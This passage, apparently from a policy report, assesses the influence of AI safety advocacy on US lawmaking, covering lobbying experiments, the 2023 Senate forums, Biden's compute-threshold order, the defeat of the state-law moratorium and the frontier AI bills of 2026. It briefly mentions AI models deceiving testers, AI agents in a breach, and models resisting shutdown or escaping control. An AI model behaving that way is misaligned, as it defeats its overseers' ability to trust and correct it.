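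Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trusted the staff member more than the lobbyists, but their figures support this only weakly. The staff member's effect initially looked like 10 points, but he had by chance received two of the most popular bills, and the adjusted estimate of 4 points is compatible with no effect. An experiment that Zelizer ran in the same legislature a year earlier provides better evidence. Briefings from the caucus raised co-sponsorship by about 5 points, a large increase given that nearly 10 percent of members co-sponsored a typical veterans' bill. Zelizer describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* how he briefed about 75 legislators himself on the caucus's behalf.

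Other experiments that Camp and colleagues discuss had mixed results. Yan found in 2020 that a phone call from an interest group made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. Grose and others found in 2022 that lobbying a legislator's staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but the same conversation in the capitol building had no effect.

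Very large effects are also doubtful because party leaders, donors, journalists, constituents and lobbyists all try to influence the same legislator on the same bill. They cannot all have large, independent effects, so legislators must ignore most appeals.

### How small an effect an experiment can detect

When an experiment finds no effect, the advocate may have failed or the sample may have been too small. Suppose an advocate briefs 200 offices and leaves 200 alone, and 10 percent of offices would co-sponsor the bill without a briefing. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

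√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = √0.0009 = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it is about two standard errors from zero, which here means 6 points. A true effect of exactly 6 points would still pass this test only about half the time, because luck pushes the estimate down as often as up. For a success rate of four in five, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.4 points. The briefings would have to raise the number of co-sponsors among the 200 offices from 20 to about 37.

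Most advocates would be pleased with a much smaller effect. Briefings that raised co-sponsorship from 10 to 14 percent would add eight co-sponsors, which could matter a great deal to a bill, but the experiment would miss an effect of that size about three times in four. Detecting it reliably would take almost 900 offices in each group, and Congress has only 535 members.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. In this example, only estimates above about 6 points are significant, so if briefings really add 3 points, any significant gain will be at least twice the true one. The large effects that Kalla and Broockman found in 191 offices and Crowley found in 96 may therefore be overstated, even if their direction is right.

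Emails are easier to study because they are cheap to send. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) describes an experiment in which Cornell researchers sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 state legislators. Humans wrote some of the messages, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human messages and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's. The gap was only about 2 points, but it was statistically significant because the sample was so large. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports no difference on three of the policy issues analysed. This may worry advocates who organise mass emails, since offices that suspect some mail is machine-written may give less weight to all the mail they receive.

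The estimates from the lobbying experiments had fairly narrow ranges, partly because so few legislators support any given item. The results are consistent with a gain of 1 to 3 points, but a gain of 10 points is unlikely, at least for this kind of information at this stage of a bill.

### Why interest need not become a vote

The experiments provide the most evidence about access. Identifying attendees as donors brought more senior people to meetings, and stories and expertise each drew more clicks. Attending a webinar may be a legislator's first step towards putting AI on the agenda. Co-sponsoring a bill goes further, but the lobbyists who tried to win co-sponsors or public statements failed. Only Crowley's trial measured effects on the text of bills, and it tested whether a bill drew on research of any kind, not whether it contained wording that a particular group wanted. None of the experiments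 shows that the contact caused a law to pass or anybody to behave differently under one.

Each step is politically riskier for a legislator than the one before. Clicking on a fact sheet takes a second and nobody finds out. Co-sponsoring a bill is a public commitment, and a vote may mean defying party leaders or a president. In the earlier example, stories drew in 17 more offices per thousand. If one in ten of those offices went on to co-sponsor a bill, the emails would have produced fewer than two extra co-sponsors per thousand offices, far too few for any experiment to detect.

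Lobbying that fails to win votes may still have influence elsewhere. Camp and colleagues tested lobbying on bills whose content was largely settled. A lobbyist may achieve more by talking to an aide who is still drafting a clause, as the Center for AI Policy says it did in three offices. The college's lobbyist also refused to let random assignment decide whether he contacted party leaders, so the researchers excluded them, and the trade association's experiment left out leaders and important committee members too. Their support matters most, and advocates will rarely agree to ignore half of them for an experiment.

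Conversations between legislators can also hide an effect. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament introduced the organization to their colleagues. If some of those colleagues had been in a comparison group, the briefings would have raised support in both groups, and the difference between the groups would have been smaller than the briefings' actual effect.

### Money and connections outside experiments

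Researchers cannot randomise a whole lobbying campaign, so they also look for patterns in ordinary politics. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington. The side with more money had only a small advantage, and rich and poor groups are often on the same side. On most of the issues, policy did not change during the study. These findings should reassure safety groups that Meta's lobbying budget does not decide the outcome, but they are discouraging for anyone who wants a new law, since the groups defending existing policy usually win.

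Lobbyists seem to earn a good deal from their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the relationship. The study measures what clients will pay for access and cannot show that they got the policies they wanted, though clients who never got anything would probably stop paying.

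*Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) examines votes in Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. Conservative groups mostly lobbied legislators from conservative districts, who were likely to agree with them already. The estimated effect of lobbying on votes was modest. The estimate depends on a statistical model that uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, so it is less reliable than a result from random assignment.

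Researchers know even less about whether lobbying changes which bills become law. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on each bill. They used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where groups' positions on each bill are public. Federal lobbying reports need not include a group's position, so they would not allow the same comparison.

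### What carries over to AI safety

The findings about access probably apply best to AI, because an office's scheduler handles a request about AI much like a request about chemicals. A safety group whose volunteers have given to campaigns might see more senior staff if it mentioned the donations. Kalla and Broockman think large donors who know legislators personally would get at least as much special treatment. Their experiment did not test this, so it offers only indirect evidence about what the funders of Leading the Future or Public First gain.

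Stories may also help safety groups get attention. An account of an AI model that deceived its testers might interest an aide as much as a technical briefing. But Schiff and Schiff's stories concerned a wrongful arrest and competition with China, which are easy to picture and do not require a legislator to believe in a disaster that has never happened. A story about human extinction differs in both respects, so it could do better or much worse.

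Politics has also changed since 2021. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies from three states to examine whether that will last. Information can influence legislators more when they have no settled view. By late 2026, many legislators had heard about AI from the president, their party and two well-funded campaign networks.

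Crowley's programme is the most encouraging for researchers who want to help rather than campaign. It suggests that legislators' offices will use evidence if someone finds out what they need and supplies it. Safety researchers could do the same, but offices may be less receptive to experts who are also promoting a bill. The programme also didn't face an opponent like Leading the Future.

If legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, fellowships that place AI experts in congressional offices could be more effective than outside briefings. That would also strengthen the case for disclosing who pays for the fellows. However, the evidence that legislators trust staff more is thin, and a caucus staff member in a state legislature is only roughly comparable to a fellow in Washington.

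Safety groups could test their briefings by randomizing the order in which they approach offices. A group that can reach about 90 offices, as ControlAI has in the US, could list 180, approach a random half first, and compare the two halves before approaching the rest. If 10 percent of offices would take the action being measured without a briefing, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points, so the test would reliably detect only effects of at least 12 or 13 points. The comparison has to include offices that decline a meeting, because leaving them out would make the two halves less comparable. Refusals would therefore make an effect harder to detect. If half of the offices decline, as in CREDO's case, a briefing that adds 12 points among those that accept adds only 6 across the half approached first. Several groups would probably have to pool their lists and agree in advance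 to publish the result even if the briefings did not work.

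## Federal decisions from 2023 to 2025

Evidence about particular decisions has to come from process tracing, because a presidential order or a Senate vote cannot be rerun with a comparison group. Three federal decisions left enough of a public record to attempt it. In 2023 the Senate took up the risks of advanced AI, and that October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

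### How AI risk reached the Senate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. Besides the six-month pause, the letter called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In April Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began work on a plan for AI legislation.

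Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, and Amodei warned that within a few years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework that included licences for advanced AI.

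Advocates had privately taken the licensing idea to Congress before Altman's testimony, which is its most obvious source. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes an email sent on 19 April, four weeks before Altman testified, by Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Alstott attached a detailed licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished. His proposal passes the hoop test, but so does any other licensing proposal from that spring, and the dates can't show which of them Blumenthal and Hawley used.

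ChatGPT is the best rival explanation for the Senate's interest. It had millions of users before the pause letter appeared, and senators would probably have held hearings on AI without any open letters. But its popularity is a weaker explanation for which risks they discussed, because a chatbot that writes essays raises obvious questions about jobs, copyright and fraud, but not about human extinction. In June Schumer announced a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, and his list of topics included "guarding against doomsday scenarios", according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). That topic probably would not have made the list if researchers and executives had not spent the spring warning about it. Safety groups share the credit with the developers, though, since Altman's signature probably influenced senators more than most of the others did.

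### Who attended the Insight Forums

Schumer and three other senators held nine forums between September and December 2023. The first brought in Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Altman and other technology executives, along with union and civil rights leaders. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists 174 participants, counting a few people twice because they came twice. Only about three represented safety groups: Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could reduce catastrophic risks. Unions had more representatives, with 13 of the 127 people Miller counted at the first seven forums.

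The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered doomsday scenarios. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon attended, as did staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and several sceptics. Schumer opened by giving each of the 17 participants thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". These were the probabilities they assigned to disaster and to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. Bourgon put his p(doom) in double digits. Russell rejected the question on the grounds that the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Russell told Miller that several participants answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI.

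Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, compared the risk to other unproven dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she noted that people often claim a new technology has escaped human control and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about such claims.

The forum did not give participants access to most of the Senate. Apart from the hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any part of the eighth forum. Five attended the ninth, on national security.

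### What the Senate roadmap kept

The four hosts published their recommendations, known as the roadmap, on 15 May 2024. The table compares them with what safety advocates and their allies had requested in 2023.

| Request in 2023 | Roadmap in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Pause the most advanced training | Nothing |
| License advanced AI | No licences, but committees should work out when to require testing before release |
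| Create a new regulator | No regulator, but committees should explore a centre where companies and government share information about risks |
| Track computing power | Prefer rules based on what a model can do, and explore substitute measures where tests fall short |
| Require independent audits | Support the development of auditing standards |
| Make developers liable for harm | Consider whether the law needs new liability standards |
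| Fund safety research | Fund the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and develop legislation on risk research |

The roadmap also encourages committees to define AGI and estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be. It asks them to consider when a powerful AI system should face export controls or become classified. These were unusual subjects for a Senate document, and they suggest that advocates influenced the text as well as the agenda. But almost every recommendation on safety "encourages" a committee to explore or consider something. The roadmap is more definite about money, and endorses at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. (Some accounts describe this as a three-year total.)

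Safety groups disagreed about how much they had won. In *Turning Vision into Action*, the Future of Life Institute praised the senators' "remarkable grasp of the critical questions" while calling regulation urgent. The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". Congress did not turn the roadmap's recommendations into a general AI safety law.

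### Whether extreme risks crowded out present harms

Deborah Raji's fear that warnings about extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation rests partly on Congress's limited time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that people in Washington felt they would "get one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. If he is right, a Senate hearing about future superintelligence may take the place of one about software that wrongly rejects tenants today.

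The forum schedule doesn't support this very well. Only one of the nine meetings, the doomsday forum, focused on long-term risk, while five covered jobs, high-impact uses such as housing and health care, elections, privacy, and copyright. Several participants at the doomsday forum also argued that work on existing harms would build the institutions needed to address later ones.

The roadmap still gave little attention to present harms. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects responses from civil rights and consumer advocates, among others. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found that the roadmap used the word "bias" only three times, twice in the appendix. But most of the advocates blamed industry influence and the priority given to defence and innovation, rather than fear of extinction. Amba Kak and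 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic". These responses suggest that advocates for present and future safety lost to the same opponents.

The public also seems able to worry about both existential risk and current harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments. According to DIZH, a Swiss digital research initiative, over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and their concern about current problems stayed high even after they read dramatic warnings. The result counters the claim that doomsday stories distract the public, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about time in Congress, where a senator who cares about both subjects may still have time to negotiate only one bill.

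### Biden's order and its computing threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while the forums were still under way. It required companies to tell the government when they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), only the companies had known these details before.

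An operation is one addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about

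6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

just enough to cross the threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, less than a quarter of the limit.

The order set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report computing clusters with fast enough internal connections that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days at maximum speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of that speed.

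While the order was in force, its main threshold covered very few models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it, though one biological model had probably crossed the lower limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that by April 2025, three months after the order ended, two publicly available models were above 10²⁶ and about 30 were above 10²⁵, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Its median forecast was 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

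*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the order's computing threshold arbitrary and says developers can sometimes build capable models with much less computing power. *Training Compute Thresholds* defends the threshold because the order used it only to decide which models deserved a closer look. Such a filter can be useful even if it flags some harmless models, but it also needs to catch the dangerous ones. A small, efficiently trained model that could help make a weapon would not have triggered the reporting requirement.

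### Where the threshold came from

Several earlier proposals contained elements of this rule. The pause letter had called for tracking large pools of computing power. At his May hearing, Altman said that computing power would be the easiest way to set a licensing threshold, though perhaps not the best. In July, almost four months before the order, Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper gave 10²⁶ operations, the same number as the order, as an example of a level above which a model might have dangerous capabilities.

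RAND worked on the order more directly. Senator Ted Cruz set out the evidence in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Before the order came out, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping the White House draft it. Politico later reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023.

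Cruz was hostile to the order. His letter describes it as a plan to control speech and doesn't list the six recommendations next to the matching clauses. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The testimony came only six weeks before the order. If Alstott was already helping with the draft by then, the overlap may show only that his testimony recommended what the White House had already privately accepted.

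Still, written drafts from an outside organisation are better evidence of influence on text than most advocates can offer. They don't establish who chose 10²⁶. That would require a RAND draft that contained the number and predated the White House's own draft. It would also help to know whether RAND took the number from *Frontier AI Regulation* or from another source.

The best rival explanation is that the officials in charge already wanted a rule based on computing power. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on advanced chip exports to China. The administration was therefore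 already treating access to computing power as a way to control AI.

This makes it hard to separate advocacy from government. Matheny had left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, which received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Buchanan told the *Examiner* that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* acknowledges that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Even so, placing like-minded experts in government may have influenced the order more than any drafts exchanged later.

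RAND's Alstott and Matheny also didn't get all they wanted. Both had proposed licensing, which would let the government refuse permission to build a dangerous model, but the order only required companies to notify the government. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that a reporting requirement would still push companies to test and secure their models, because they would not want to look irresponsible.

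### How long the order lasted

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months. In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz cites, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws.

Some of the order's ideas outlasted it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order set an important precedent by showing that a government could run a reporting system based on computing power, although nobody had tested whether companies would report honestly. California used the order's 10²⁶ threshold in its 2025 law on frontier developers. An advocate who helped get the number into the federal order could claim a more lasting effect on state law than on federal policy.

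In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit new models for government review. It came after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order a notable departure for a deregulatory administration. But participation is voluntary, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) says the order expressly bars using the testing framework to create a licensing requirement. Trump's reversal suggests that an alarming product can put safety back on a president's agenda after years of advocacy have failed to keep it there.

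### The vote against a ban on state AI laws

The fight over state laws began with a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May 2025. The clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and safety groups wanted to stop it. Supporters made the usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws and also said the ban would help American companies compete with China. Cruz, by then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause to fit the Senate's budget rules and tied it to federal grants for internet access.

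Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a version that would have lasted five years, but she abandoned the deal on 30 June. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), she, the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and the Republican Susan Collins submitted an amendment that evening to remove the clause entirely. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

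The margin overstates the strength of the opposition to the ban. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* reports that Cruz voted for the amendment and that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. After the compromise collapsed, supporters of the ban had little to gain from defending it during an all-night session. Republican leaders mainly wanted to pass the tax bill, which passed only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*.

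The vote could have been closer a day earlier. Republicans held 53 seats, so even a united Democratic caucus of 47 would have needed four Republican votes to remove the five-year version. Blackburn and Collins would have provided two, and Hawley had also criticised the ban in public. Blackburn's decision may therefore have mattered a great deal, so it is important to establish who or what persuaded her.

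### Who defeated the ban

State officials have a strong claim to credit for defeating the ban. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed it in May, and 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in late June. Their objections mattered to the senators whose votes were in doubt. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), Republican opponents thought their states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to internet grants. The objection about grants had little to do with AI and would have existed without any safety movement.

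The evidence of influence on Blackburn herself is strongest for child-safety groups and artists. In her statement explaining why she had left the deal, she said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it blocked the states from regulating AI. Tennessee, her home state, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. These may not have been her real reasons, and five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee. But if she left the deal with that campaign in mind, she was still responding to people in Tennessee who cared about children and music.

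The evidence that safety groups had influence is weaker. Encode says it built and ran the coalition against preemption, and Route Fifty credits "tech advocacy pushback" along with pressure from lawmakers. But the senators who led the amendment did not use the safety groups' main argument. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. She did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. If fear of catastrophic AI had moved the Senate, the moratorium's leading opponents would probably have said so.

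Safety groups may also have contributed by bringing together organisations with different concerns and letting the most persuasive ones make the case. This work leaves few public traces. Emails in which Encode connected a governor's office or a musicians' union with a wavering senator would support its claim, but a press release listing the coalition's members would not.

Whoever deserves the credit for the Senate vote, safety groups had a lot to gain from it. In July 2025 almost no state law dealt with extreme risks, but California enacted its law on frontier developers in September, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December. The vote had consequences for AI developers because a ten-year ban would probably have made both laws much harder to enforce.

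### The second attempt and Trump's order

Republican leaders in the House returned to preemption in November, when they considered adding it to the annual defence bill. Trump publicly supported a single federal standard, but too many Republicans still opposed the idea, and the leaders had dropped it by early December. The ban had now failed twice in five months (Quartz, 2025). Republican governors objected again, as did safety groups and children's advocates. There was no recorded vote this time, so it is even harder to tell which opponents mattered most.

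Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. It also made some internet funding depend on whether a state had such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's laws would remain in force unless a court blocked them or Congress overrode them. A later president could also revoke the order as easily as Trump had revoked Biden's.

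In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, which became the starting point for the preemption proposals of 2026. He told them to leave state child-safety laws in place but made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Like the evidence from July, this suggests that the White House had concluded it could not win a fight with children's advocates and was less worried about the AI safety groups.

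## The frontier AI bills of 2026

Safety groups spent much of 2025 defending state laws. In 2026 members of Congress began to write the federal rules for advanced models that the groups had wanted since 2023, although some of the bills would also override state laws. None of the bills had become law by early December. They are still useful evidence of the groups' influence on legislative text, because the groups put their requests in writing and anyone can compare those requests with the bills.

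### What the coalition asked for

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories listed what they called the minimum for a federal framework. They wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also wanted the law to require independent evaluation of advanced models, including those that companies use only internally, and to let states pass stricter laws of their own.

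Encode, the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups signed the letter, as did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A year earlier, the senators who led the fight against the moratorium on state AI laws had talked about robocalls and deepfakes instead. Safety groups may have persuaded their allies in the meantime, but the allies had also just seen a summer of break-ins by AI agents, which the letter cites as its main reason for urgency.

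The coalition's requests were moderate by the standards of that autumn. It did not ask for a pause or a ban, and ControlAI, which wants to ban superintelligence, did not sign.

### How the proposals compare

The table sets the three requests against six proposals. A dash means no provision reported.

| Proposal | Status in early December | Binding standards set by government | Mandatory independent evaluation | Floor that keeps stronger state laws |
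|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced | Partly | Yes, for large developers | No |
| FRONTIER Act, November rewrite | Drafted; summary released without bill text | No change reported | Yes, with new audits of AI that helps to build AI | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Drafted and circulated in October | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Only on shutting systems down | – | – |
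| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced | Goes further, with a ban and a pause | – | – |
| Warner's framework | Published in July | Partly | Testing led by a federal standards body | – |

The table leaves out two Senate measures because their terms were not available for comparison: a draft from Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and a bill from the Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

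### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, by taking actions such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

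A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety plans that large developers must publish and follow. These requirements would be binding, but they would mainly concern what a plan has to cover. Each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds and decide whether to release a model. Brad Carson, who leads both ARI and Public First, objected in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems would be the ones weighing the costs and benefits.

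Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This comparison could be difficult because nobody can yet measure the probability of a catastrophe precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 3 percent. Suppose a company expects $20 billion of benefits from a model that might help cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails.

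The bill is stronger on independent evaluation. Large developers would need a yearly audit from a firm with no financial interest in them. "Very large" developers, which have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed private evaluator. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation could cost a developer $1 million a day. The Under Secretary would later write conflict-of-interest rules that would determine, among other things, whether non-profits such as METR qualify as evaluators.

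The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days at a time. As a concession to developers, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds.

### What the other proposals would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

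OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied. California's reporting rule has a similar gap. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach, because it treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

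The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar enforcement of any other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law authorizing it expressly refers to the Commerce Secretary's procedure. If both bills passed unchanged, a developer could use this clause to challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order in court.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block dangerous releases and would require testing, independent evaluation and a security programme. It would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls this a contradiction, because Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are compatible if the draft would be a strong law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable"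 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. For the coalition, the draft would mean accepting the loss of state powers in exchange for audits. Two or three weeks earlier, the letter had rejected any such trade that left weaker federal standards in place.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Some existing models could arguably do one or two of these things already, so the scope of the ban depends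 heavily on whether a model must meet every criterion.

Warner's July framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, plans another bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable ones) until safeguards are in place. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. These plans bring parts of the safety movement's agenda into Congress, but proposing a plan requires much less agreement than passing a bill.

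### How the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause changed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The sponsors changed its treatment of state laws twice in less than six months.

| Version | State rules it would override | State rules that would survive | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Rules that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Rules on the use and deployment of AI | Three years |
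| July bill, Section 9(b) | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for users and deployers, child protection and state purchasing | No end date |
| November summary | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Rules more protective than the federal ones | No end date reported |

Suppose a state required two safety audits a year and Congress required one. The June draft would suspend the state's rule for three years, the July bill would block it permanently, and the November version would let it stand. The outcome is less clear if a state demands faster incident reports than Congress but covers fewer kinds of incident, because somebody would have to decide whether the state's rule was "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises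 this question, which nobody can answer until the bill text appears.

### Who narrowed the clause in July

The June draft met immediate opposition. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, wrote to Congress to oppose the three-year freeze. Bullock (2026) liked the draft's safety rules but argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

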